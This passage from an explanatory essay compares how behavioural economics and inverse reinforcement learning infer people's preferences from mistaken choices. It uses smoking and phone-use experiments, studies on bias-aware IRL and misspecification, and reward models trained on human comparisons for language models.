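In the smoking experiment, smokers overestimated their abstinence by nearly 100 percent "across all incentive levels". If that was true at each payment separately, the result resembles the last column, where the prediction is always double the outcome. But the researchers interpret the gap as a sign of present bias, and a steady pull can also produce a constant ratio over a limited range of payments. To settle the question, researchers would need to observe a group of smokers who sincerely want a very large payment and still fail to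 earn it.

Advance notice complicates even that test, because a smoker who knows about the payment may avoid the bar all week. Money can then reduce cue-triggered errors even if it has no influence once the hot mode begins. A researcher could rule this out by raising the payment without warning after the smoker arrives at the bar. For the same reason, the 39 percent fall in phone use under the bonus shows that much of this use responds to money, but not that people respond to money in the middle of a lapse.

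In *Neural autopilot and context-sensitivity of habits*, Li describes a model in which familiar surroundings trigger a habit when its reward has been reliable. One sign of such a habit is that people keep doing it after the reward has lost its value. Li extends this idea to consumers, whose responses to different changes in price and quality could show which purchases are habitual. Li also proposes using machine learning on field data to find the cues that trigger habits.

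Researchers have begun to look for similar patterns in phone use. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) uses wearable sensors and information about people's surroundings to predict which social media sessions they will regret. It cites a finding by Reinecke and Hofmann that more than half of all sessions conflict with other important goals. Clusters of regretted sessions in particular places would fit the theory of cues. However, people also reach for their phones when they have little else to do, so a cluster of sessions at a bus stop could reflect a sensible choice. Regret helps to separate sessions triggered by cues from sensible ones, although people may also regret a choice that was reasonable at the time.

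The phone experiment may provide another test, because the researchers randomly assigned how long people had to wait to extend a limit. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief based on the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe forthcoming work on these delays with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer. If temptation fades quickly, even a two-minute wait could prevent much unwanted use while leaving people free to continue when they have good reason to. If people ask for more time but no longer want it when the wait ends, that would suggest the temptation was temporary, since a constant temptation would be as strong after 20 minutes as before.

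### How the phone estimates have aged

The 2026 brief repeats the 31 percent estimate from the 2020 data, but the apps have changed since then. Short videos chosen by an algorithm are now much more common and may be harder to resist. The experiment also took place at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when 88 percent of participants said they were using their phones more, although their answers suggested little change in self-control problems. The effects were similar among participants under 30, but nobody under 18 took part.

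Nautilus' *You're Probably Not Addicted to Social Media* (2025) reports that most people overestimate how addicted they are. This is a reason to be careful with questionnaires, but it matters less for the 31 percent estimate, which comes mainly from recorded use, predictions and responses to treatment.

People may also use social media more than they would like because other people use it. Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) found that social media seems to benefit users when researchers consider each user alone, but that the total effect is negative once they include the harm to people who stay off it. A student might wish that the whole class would leave Instagram and still prefer to stay as long as the others do. She would say that she uses it too much, but her use is not a mistake, and a limit on her own phone would leave her worse off. This could explain some of the gap between participants'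 actual and ideal use, but it cannot easily explain why they paid for limits that applied only to themselves.

### Taking well-informed people as the standard

Economists can also compare people who are likely to make a mistake with people who are not. They treat the choices of well-informed or attentive people as a guide to what everyone else would choose with the same knowledge or attention. Chetty and colleagues' experiment on sales tax is an example.

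Suppose that 15 percent of adults in a town smoke, but only 5 percent of its doctors do. If doctors choose correctly and have the same tastes as everyone else, two thirds of the town's smokers would not smoke if they were as well informed as doctors. But people who care a lot about their health may be more likely to become doctors. If 10 percent of the other adults would smoke even with a doctor's knowledge, the share falls to one third. Adjusting for age and income does not solve the problem, because two people with the same age and income can differ in how much they enjoy a cigarette.

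Random assignment makes it much safer to assume that the groups being compared have the same tastes. The phone experiment randomly assigned limits to some people and used their behaviour as the standard for people without limits. This still required the limits to correct people's mistakes and change nothing else. Well-informed smokers are a weaker standard, because a doctor who knows what cigarettes do to her lungs can still light one by mistake.

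## How inverse reinforcement learning treats errors

The smoking and phone experiments were each designed to collect the evidence needed to measure a particular kind of error, such as naivety or steady temptation. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) have usually started with behaviour alone and treated departures from the best action as random. They use the softmax formula, as do economists who study dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust date the economic work to the 1980s and IRL to more than a decade later, and show that the two fields reached the formula in different ways.

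### Two derivations of one formula

In the economic derivation, the randomness comes from influences on the smoker's reward that only she can see. If these influences are independent and follow a slightly lopsided bell curve called the type 1 extreme value distribution, her choice probabilities match the softmax formula exactly, even though she always takes the best action.

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, makes no claim about hidden reasons. The researcher records averages of the person's behaviour, such as how often she smokes and how often she visits the bar. Many policies would reproduce those averages, and the researcher picks the most random one, so as to assume no more than the data require. The measure of randomness is entropy:

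$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln \pi(a\mid s)$$

The result is the same as if she were maximising her reward plus $\sigma$ times the entropy of her policy. Let $\pi$ be her probability of abstaining. She would then choose $\pi$ to maximise

$$\pi Q_{\text{abstain}}+(1-\pi)Q_{\text{smoke}}+\sigma H(\pi)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q_{\text{abstain}}-Q_{\text{smoke}}=\sigma\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

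which is the softmax formula rearranged.

Taken literally, this describes a person who likes being unpredictable, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone would. They mention a more plausible interpretation by Matejka and McKay, in which people need effort to learn how good each option is. People who use that effort optimally make softmax choices.

Bayesian IRL (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) treats the randomness in choices as error. It assumes the smoker compares actions as if she will choose perfectly from next week on. So, unlike the addicts in Bernheim and Rangel's model, she would never stay away from the bar to protect herself from her own future mistakes.

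### The smoker's record under three interpretations

For the invented smoker, who abstained in 80 weeks out of 100, the softmax formula gives the gap mentioned earlier of $\sigma\ln 4$, or 1.39$\sigma$. This preference is mild compared with the noise. With a gap of 5$\sigma$, she would smoke in fewer than 1 week in 100. The formula does not give the value of $\sigma$ in dollars.

Her payments to the clinic help to settle that, and are also evidence about what the randomness means. Suppose first that the randomness is error, so each lapse makes her worse off by 1.39$\sigma$. If she knows that she lapses one week in five, her payment of 10 dollars implies, as before, that a lapse makes her worse off by at least 50 dollars, so $\sigma$ is at least 36 dollars.

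Now suppose that the randomness comes from good reasons that only she can see. In the economic model, being free to choose is worth $\sigma\ln\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$ on average. This exceeds the value of always abstaining by

$$\sigma\ln\left(1+\tfrac14\right)\approx 0.22\sigma$$

The clinic would therefore make her worse off by 0.22$\sigma$ a week, because it would stop her from smoking in exactly the weeks when smoking was best. She would refuse it even if it were free, so her payment is evidence against this interpretation, unless she finds it unpleasant just to have cigarettes within reach.

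A third interpretation, from Bernheim and Rangel's model, is that she has a 20 percent chance of entering the hot mode each week. She would lapse in about 20 weeks out of 100 whether each lapse cost her 1 dollar or 1,000, so how often she lapses doesn't show how strongly she wants to abstain. A researcher who applied the softmax formula could even conclude that such a smoker prefers to smoke.

| Share of weeks in which a cue makes her smoke | Preference for abstaining, according to the softmax formula |
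|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.94$\sigma$ |
| 20 percent | 1.39$\sigma$ |
| 50 percent | None |
| 80 percent | −1.39$\sigma$, a preference for smoking |

Her wish to abstain could be equally strong in all four cases.

The two accounts of error predict different effects when the stakes change. If $\sigma$ is 36 dollars, a 36-dollar prize for abstaining would widen the gap from 1.39$\sigma$ to 2.39$\sigma$, and she would smoke in about 8 weeks out of 100 instead of 20. If she smokes only in the hot mode, and money has no effect on her there, the prize would prevent a lapse only if it led her to avoid cues beforehand.

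### Data, scale and aims

The two fields' different aims have led to a large difference in scale.

| | Dynamic discrete choice | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Predicting and judging untried policies | Training machines to perform complex tasks |
| Usual data | Records of a sample of people's situations and choices | Demonstrations by people whom the researcher treats as experts |
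| Usual source of randomness | Influences that the observer cannot see | A preference for entropy, or error |
| Example of scale | 44 quantities, estimated from 1,605 young men (Hai and Heckman) | 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips on Google Maps |

Even a very large dataset can contain little about each person. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans point out that internet companies often have brief snapshots of many people but seldom a long record of one person's life. Suppose a survey questions different smokers each week and always finds that 20 percent of them smoked. Every smoker may lapse one week in five, or a fifth may smoke every week while the others never do. A researcher who fitted one softmax formula to the whole group would get a gap of 1.39$\sigma$ in both cases.

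A researcher also has to decide what counts as an action before inferring anything from a recording. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex. The blow may reveal nothing about the pilot's values, but software that labels it as an ordinary action treats it as evidence of those values. The same problem arises when someone lights a cigarette in the hot mode.

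Researchers in both fields test their estimates in changed conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Todd and Wolpin, who estimated a structural model from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. In an IRL study, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk from demonstrations, then disabled two of its legs. A robot trained with an older method failed completely, but one that used a reward designed to carry over to new conditions learned to crawl.

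Walking is an uncontroversial goal for a robot, so the crawling robot shows that the researchers had captured something useful. People disagree about what a smoker's goal is, and a model could correctly predict her lapses in a new city while still treating every one as a preference. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work in either field on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality.

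### Walking past the doughnut shop

Some IRL researchers have tried to model errors explicitly. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) began with a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. They warned that a model might predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values. They therefore included temptation and false beliefs in a model of how an agent plans, which let them calculate the combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases most likely to have produced a given sequence of actions.

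In one model, an agent walks around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. It discounts a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$, and may be naive or sophisticated about this. In one episode, it heads for a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop it passes, although a nearer branch of the same shop was available from the start. This route is hard to explain if the agent wanted a doughnut all along, or if it wanted the cafe and could easily resist doughnuts.

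An example with invented distances shows what we can infer from a naive walker's route. Let $k$ be 1, and let the cafe be worth $C$ and a doughnut $D$. The nearer branch is 2 steps from the start, and the cafe is 5 steps from the start. The other branch is right beside the route, 3 steps along.

- At the start, the cafe is worth $C/6$ to her and the nearer doughnut $D/3$. She sets off for the cafe only if $C$ is more than $2D$.
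- At the second branch, the doughnut is worth $D$ and the cafe, now 2 steps away, is worth $C/3$. She goes in only if $C$ is less than $3D$.

The cafe must therefore be worth between two and three times as much as the doughnut. Evans and colleagues' algorithm supports a similar conclusion: if the agent is naive, it values the cafe more, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. The other possibility is that its behaviour is very noisy.

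In another episode, the agent takes a longer route to the cafe and never passes the tempting shop. A sophisticated agent would do this to avoid temptation, much as Bernheim and Rangel's smoker stays at home. But if there is a closed noodle shop on the longer route, the agent may instead have been heading there, not knowing it was closed. The algorithm gives each explanation a probability.

Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against human judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people knew that the agent had accurate information and had seen it choose the cafe twice before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and for each route their three most common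 explanations were also the algorithm's top three.

The third experiment showed 50 people an agent that chose the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. The algorithm gave a probability of 59 percent that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of the people thought it did. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result does not show that most people would think the agent preferred the cafe.

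Agreement with human judges is also a limited test. It shows that the algorithm makes assumptions similar to ours, but people can misjudge one another. Evans and colleagues themselves called for a better standard.

### Alice puts off her paper

Steinhardt and Evans compare two models of a hypothetical person, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1 unit on the day she does it, and finishing brings a later reward $R$, which the observer wants to estimate. She relaxes for eight days and does the work on the ninth.

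An agent who planned perfectly would work on the first day or not at all, since finishing early is slightly better. One of the models assumes that Alice plans this way, apart from random softmax noise. The other also allows for hyperbolic discounting.

| What the observer has seen | Random noise only | Hyperbolic discounting possible |
|---|---|---|
| She relaxes on day 1 | The reward is probably small compared with the work | She may care about the reward but be putting the work off |
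| She has relaxed for six days | The reward is almost certainly worth less than the work | It remains uncertain whether she cares |
| She works on day 9 | The estimate of the reward returns to roughly where it began | It was never likely enough that she did not care to be confident of it |

When Alice finally works, the noise-only model can explain the whole sequence only as very erratic behaviour, so the nine days provide almost no information about what she wants.

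An example shows why a person who cares might behave like this. Suppose the reward is 2.5 and arrives the day after she works, and she is naive and discounts by $1/(1+d)$. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she waits. She makes the same comparison every morning until the ninth, when waiting would mean giving up the reward. She then works, because 0.25 is more than 0.

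An assistant that used the noise-only model would conclude by the sixth day that Alice did not care about her paper, and might suggest that she watch a film. Including discounting in the model prevents this error, but the researchers had to think of discounting in advance.

### Learning the errors together with the reward

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid listing biases beforehand. They represented the planner with a neural network trained on behaviour. Since behaviour alone fits any reward function, they had to add assumptions.

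One method assumes that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. In one version, the agent's reward is known in some of the tasks. This version trains a neural network to plan as the agent does in those tasks, then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain the agent's behaviour in the others. The other version uses no known rewards but assumes that the agent is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

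In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah said that he could not formally define "planning in the same way", because a sufficiently complicated planner can behave differently in every task and still be a single planner. He and his colleagues instead used one neural network for all the tasks and relied on the tendency of such networks to find simple solutions.

The researchers tested the method on simulated agents in grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. The agents were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each type also had a version with softmax noise. After inferring a reward function, they gave it to a perfect planner and measured how much of the available true reward the planner collected. They also tested how well each method predicted an agent's moves when the walls were in new places.

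| Method | Average share of true reward collected | Share of the optimal agent's moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that the agent is optimal | 67.0 percent | 61.3 percent |
| Assume softmax choice | 79.7 percent | 59.8 percent |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 percent | 62.0 percent |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 percent | 63.6 percent |
| Learn both, with no such starting point | 2.6 percent | 72.4 percent |

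The method in the last row predicted behaviour best but recovered almost none of the reward. Its planner and reward function were accurate only in combination, so the reward function was useless by itself. This shows in practice that a researcher cannot choose between theories of what someone wants by checking which best predicts that person's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was smaller than the harm done by replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network. Their results for agents without noise support this. With naive agents, an exact algorithm that ignored their bias led to 96.1 percent of the true reward, compared with 91.1 percent for the better of the two learning methods. But with noisy naive agents, the exact algorithm led to only 47.7 percent and the learning method to 98.5 percent. People's behaviour is noisy as well as biased,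 so the conclusion may not apply to them, but the study did not test people.

The reward in some tasks can plausibly be known. Kőszegi and Rabin relied on this when they inferred a gambler's false belief from her bets for money, then used it to interpret her bets for fruit. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who could safely assume that a server wants to win the game, and so inferred from the players' choice of serves that they had distorted beliefs about which serves would win. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of the prize and so should be exactly twice as valuable as one.

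A researcher who learned how the smoker errs with lottery tickets would then have to assume that she errs in the same way near the bar. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption very strong, because people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

### Errors that reveal preferences

A bias can make preferences easier to infer, but only if the researcher models it correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent that stands near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from its move. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger. Treating a biased person as merely noisy, however, can be worse than making no inference at all.

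Uncertainty can help for a similar reason. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. For example, a doctor might treat a patient whenever the chance of disease is high enough. If every patient is either almost certainly ill or almost certainly healthy, her decisions reveal little about how she weighs a missed case against an unnecessary treatment. If the chances vary widely and she starts treating at 20 percent, she must regard a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The paper shows that researchers can sometimes identify such trade-offs exactly even when the person does not decide optimally.

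### Inattentive drivers and imperfect experts

More recent work has tried to describe errors more realistically. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) modelled drivers who plan with a simplified picture of the road. A driver decides which objects to attend to by weighing each object's usefulness for planning against the mental effort of attending to it. She may also have habits, such as overlooking ice because she learned to drive in a warm place.

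Banerjee and colleagues simulated a simple world in which a driver tended to overlook ice. She earned 100 points for reaching her goal, lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, and had a 40 percent chance of slipping when she crossed ice. They then fitted a standard IRL model that could explain her route only by noise, her discount rate or a liking for ice. The last explanation would mistake her oversight for a preference. The fitted driver was more erratic than the original, sometimes failed to reach the goal and largely avoided one of the two ice patches that the original crossed.

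Their own method recovered the habits of 1,000 simulated drivers fairly well for ice and cones, but less well for parked cars, because hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers paid attention to parked cars whatever their habits were. In this theory, as in softmax choice, errors become rarer as the stakes rise, so the theory is unlikely to describe a smoker in the hot mode.

The method also worked with 215 simulated drivers in ten scenes from real traffic, using about 12 minutes of driving from each. But Banerjee and colleagues assumed they knew what the drivers wanted and inferred only the errors. They left to future work the harder problem of inferring both together, as well as tests on human drivers.

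In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require only an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses by behaving imperfectly, and do not model the cause of the errors. Each limit rules out some reward functions, and the researcher keeps those consistent with every demonstrator.

Suppose the smoker's imperfect choices in a one-week version of the problem cost her at most 10 dollars a week on average. If abstaining is better by $g$ dollars, she loses $0.2g$, so $g$ is at most 50. If smoking is better by $g$ dollars, she loses $0.8g$ by abstaining so often, so $g$ is at most 12.50. Now add a second smoker with the same preferences who smokes in only 5 weeks out of 100 and loses at most 2 dollars a week on average. By the same reasoning, abstaining can be better by at most 40 dollars, or smoking by at most about 2.10.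 Together the two records leave a narrower range than the first alone, and most of it favours abstaining.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a grid with 20 shortcuts and up to 20 demonstrators, each of whom knew only one shortcut. They measured the error in the learned reward as the gap, under that reward, between the truly best route and the highest-scoring route. As they added demonstrators, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the algorithm learned from what demonstrators did most often, and most of them ignored any given shortcut.

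The method works well here because the demonstrators have different gaps in their knowledge, so at least one of them shows the right action at each shortcut. If most smokers lapse in the same bars, adding more smokers would help much less. The researcher also needs a way to set the limits. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them, but a smoker's choices do not reveal how much worse off her lapses leave her.

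### The comparisons that train language models

Developers of language models often train them on human comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The developer fits a reward model to these choices and then trains the language model to produce answers that it scores highly. The usual formula for fitting the reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is softmax choice between two options:

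$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A)+\exp(r_B)}$$

If 80 percent of raters prefer answer $A$, the fitted gap in reward is again $\ln 4$, or 1.39. As with the smoker's 80 weeks, this percentage could have several causes. All the raters may slightly prefer $A$ and sometimes choose carelessly. Four fifths may prefer $A$ while the rest sincerely prefer $B$. Or $A$ may contain an error that only a fifth noticed. In the last case, the formula assigns the higher reward to the answer that most raters would reject if they had checked it, and adding more raters of the same kind would not change that.

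Kim and colleagues note that the people who supervise language models are imperfect and differ from one another. They tested their method with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic problems that required up to five tools, such as addition and division. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly, a different one for each, and made a wrong call whenever a problem needed another, so four of the five were wrong on every tool.

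The researchers then checked how often the trained model scored a correct solution above a nearly correct one. A model that gave every solution the same score would get 50 percent. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32 percent across different numbers of demonstrators, so it had learned to favour common errors. The new method averaged 70 percent, and reached 75 percent with all five demonstrators.

This is evidence that a language model can learn a goal that none of its demonstrators fully achieves, if their errors differ and the researcher sets a suitable limit on those errors. It is weaker evidence about understanding people, because the demonstrators were simulated, their errors followed a simple rule, and arithmetic has right answers to check the result against.

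### Economic evidence in IRL studies

These IRL studies have used a few of the kinds of evidence that economists rely on, though mostly in simulations.

| Evidence | Use in the IRL studies |
|---|---|
| Avoidance of temptation | Evans and colleagues inferred sophistication from a simulated detour |
| Choices with a known aim | Shah and colleagues learned errors from tasks with known rewards; Banerjee and colleagues assumed a known reward throughout |
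| A separate measure of how much errors cost | Kim and colleagues set the limits themselves |
| Judgements about what someone wants | Evans and colleagues asked onlookers |
| Stated intentions and relapse after a decision to quit | None |
| People's predictions of their own behaviour | None |
| Payments for commitment | None |
| Random payments for changing behaviour | None |
| Craving, pupil size and other bodily measures | None |

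The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* describes a plan to compare algorithms' inferences with people's own judgements about their preferences, which would be closer to asking the smoker what she prefers than to asking an onlooker.

Some of the missing evidence would be easy to add. Paying a clinic is an action, so a researcher could include it in Evans and colleagues' model as another step the agent can take before reaching the bar. Intentions and pupil measurements would be harder to add because they aren't actions. The researcher would first have to specify how they depend on the person's preferences and errors.

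## What happens when the model of mistakes is wrong

Someone who keeps forgetting a password has to keep resetting it. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an IRL algorithm with no model of forgetting might conclude that this person wants to reset passwords. The cause is misspecification, the use of a model that omits or misstates how people come to act as they do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that every model of human behaviour will be misspecified, except perhaps in very narrow domains. An observer therefore needs to know whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred preferences.

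### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave two definitions of when an inferred reward function is as good as the true one. Under the looser definition, two reward functions are equivalent if the same policies are best under both. The stricter one also requires them to rank all the other policies in the same order.

Let $f$ be the process that the observer thinks turns the person's reward function into a policy, and $g$ the process that really does. If her true reward function is $R$, the observer sees the policy $g(R)$ and infers a reward function $R'$ that would explain it:

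$$f(R')=g(R)$$

The method is robust to the difference between $f$ and $g$ if $R'$ is equivalent to $R$ whatever her preferences are. Skalse and Abate assumed that the observer knows the policy exactly, so any error comes from the model, not from too little data.

| Model the observer assumes | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
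| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Softmax choice | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong noise level, $\sigma$ |
| Maximum entropy | A wrong weight on entropy, and others that are hard to describe simply | A wrong weight on entropy |

If the observer assumes that choices are optimal, a single lapse changes the conclusion. If the smoker faces the same situation every week, abstaining in 80 weeks and smoking in 20, the observer must infer that she is indifferent, because a perfect planner would do both only if they were equally good.

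The softmax model tolerates mistakes better, but it can still rank some options wrongly. Suppose a smoker likes abstaining best, nicotine gum second and smoking least. Out of 100 weeks, she abstains in 70 and chews gum in 10, and cues make her smoke in the other 20. The model correctly infers that abstaining is best, but it ranks smoking above gum. An assistant relying on this ranking would offer her cigarettes instead of gum in a week when she could not abstain.

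A wrong noise level does no harm because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about demonstrators who are more or less random than the observer thinks.

As the earlier comparison of lapse rates showed, the softmax model is wrong even about which action is best once cues make the smoker lapse more than half the time. It can make this mistake about her choices near the bar no matter how rarely she lapses at home.

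### A slightly wrong discount factor

These guarantees also require the observer to know how the person discounts the future and what each action leads to. In 2023 Skalse and Abate proved that an error in either can change which policies look best. They presumed that a small error would still give a similar ranking, but left the question open.

A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024) returned to the problem in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between two reward functions by comparing how they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Comparing the reward values directly would be misleading. If smoking has a reward of 0, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for abstaining are almost equal but lead to opposite choices, while rewards of 1 and 100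 are far apart but lead to the same choice.

By this measure, even a tiny error in the discount factor or in what actions are assumed to lead to can produce an error of about 0.5, so the inferred reward function may be no better than one picked at random. These results cover the optimal, softmax and maximum-entropy models.

A small error in the assumed discount factor can reverse an inferred preference. Suppose a smoker can take a treatment that causes her 90 units of discomfort now and brings a benefit a year later. Her discount factor is 0.90 a year, and her choices show that treatment is worth 2 units more to her than carrying on as she is. The benefit is therefore 92/0.90, or about 102.2 units. An observer who knows the discomfort but thinks her discount factor is 0.93 infers a benefit of 92/0.93, or about 98.9. His estimate is only 3 percent too low. But if an assistant later combined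 it with her real discount factor, treatment would appear to be worth 0.90 × 98.9 − 90, or about −1, and the assistant would advise her against it.

The smaller the error in the discount factor, the larger the costs and benefits must be to reverse the conclusion. If the observer thought the factor was 0.901, the cost would have to be more than 1,800 units. But published estimates of how people discount vary widely, so errors of a few percentage points are likely.

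Skalse and Abate also proved that small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful, for any model in which choices change continuously with rewards. For example, a smoker who very slightly prefers to abstain might abstain in 50.2 percent of weeks, and one who very slightly prefers to smoke might abstain in 49.8 percent. An observer whose figures are off by half a percentage point could mistake one for the other.

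These are worst-case results, in which one badly inferred reward function is enough to rule out a guarantee. A smoker who is nearly indifferent loses little if an assistant gets her preference backwards, yet this counts as a complete reversal under the measure. She could lose a lot if she strongly wants to abstain but smokes half the time because of cues. The theorems show that IRL is not guaranteed to infer preferences accurately under these errors, but they don't show how often it will get them badly wrong.

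### When a better model gives better answers

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether better models of behaviour reliably give better estimates of preferences. They began with a case in which a nearly perfect model fails. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown quantity $\theta$ determines whether low or high numbers are better for her. Low numbers are better, so $\theta$ is close to 0. But she greatly overvalues the numbers in a tiny strip next to 1, and the observer's model doesn't account for this. He happens to see her pick 1 and infers that $\theta$ is close to 1, which is nearly the largest possible error.

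Her behaviour is otherwise what the observer's model predicts. If the strip is a trillionth wide, she can be a billion times more likely to pick a number there than the model predicts, and the chance that she does so is still below one in a thousand. Hong and colleagues proved that such a person is possible for any observations and any assumed model if actions vary continuously. They think such a person is unlikely in practice, because her errors would have to fall exactly on the actions that the observer records.

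They also proved a more hopeful result. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the ones the observer infers. Let $D$ be the gap between the real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. (The measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probabilities.) Under two conditions, the expected error satisfies

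$$E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

so improving the model lowers the limit on the error in the reward.

One condition is that a single reward function fits the person's behaviour best. The other, called strong log-concavity, requires the fit to get worse at least as fast as a rate set by the constant $c$ as the reward parameters move away from their best values. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where moving up is best when the reward is low or high but not in between.

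Bernheim and Rangel's smoker also fails the second condition, because how often she lapses does not depend on how strongly she wants to abstain. The theorem therefore sets no limit on the error.

Even when the conditions hold, the limit may be too high to be useful. For a person with discount factor $\delta^*$ whom the observer credits with $\tilde\delta$, Hong and colleagues show that

$$D\le\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\delta)(1-\delta^*)}\,|\tilde\delta-\delta^*|$$

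where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the right-hand side is 200. For comparison, a model that predicts that the smoker will abstain half the time, when she really abstains 80 percent of the time, has a $D$ of only 0.19.

The experiments gave better results than these limits suggest. In three simulated grids, an agent could head for a distant goal past pools of lava or stop at a nearer point with a smaller reward. It had a 30 percent chance of moving in a direction it did not intend. Some agents underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted, but the observer assumed that their only mistakes were random. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew more slowly than the error in the observer's model.

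Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the observer a model that mixed this program with a nearly perfect player. The observer estimated the pad's location more accurately as the share of human behaviour in the mixture rose.

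This is encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number, and the researchers knew its true value. They also improved the model by moving it directly towards the players' real behaviour. Nobody can do this for the smoker without knowing how she would behave under each possible preference. Skalse and Abate add that in most real cases several reward functions fit the data equally well, which violates the first condition. They also say it is unclear when the second condition holds.

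### Biases that reveal more than rational choice

A bias can reveal preferences if the observer understands it, as the over-optimistic agent near the hole showed by heading for the larger reward. *Human irrationality* reports a similar result for a simulated driver merging into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her reward function. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged as she did.

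An observer who knew how far ahead the driver planned had to choose between four possible reward functions. The observer typically gave the true one a probability of 50 percent when the driver planned three steps ahead, 44 percent for five steps, and 25 percent, no better than a guess, for seven. These percentages are converted from the paper's measure of accuracy.

An observer who misunderstands an agent's bias can badly misjudge its preferences. In another simulation, a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for it to consider. An observer who assumes softmax choice infers that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the large one. Across the simulated environments, using the wrong model harmed the inferences much more than the biases themselves did.

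But in many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias without knowing its strength did much better than one that assumed softmax choice. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness gave better results than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. This is a good reason to include a rough model of cue-triggered mistakes instead of waiting for an exact one, although the simulations did not include a hot mode.

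*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) found that modelling biases greatly improved the reward models that developers use to train language models. Three out of four responses to each question in the training data were biased. Reward models that assumed a fixed noise level were right about 1.7 percent of the time on one set of questions, compared with 67.6 percent for a method that adjusted the assumed noise to allow for bias. On another set, the figures were 9 to 10 percent and 49.2 percent.

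The researchers could measure these gains because they knew the true reward functions. *Human irrationality* explains why the same check is difficult with people. To compare an inferred reward function with a volunteer's real one, researchers would first have to find out what she wants, and they could get that wrong too if they misunderstood her biases.

### Ninety-nine dull days

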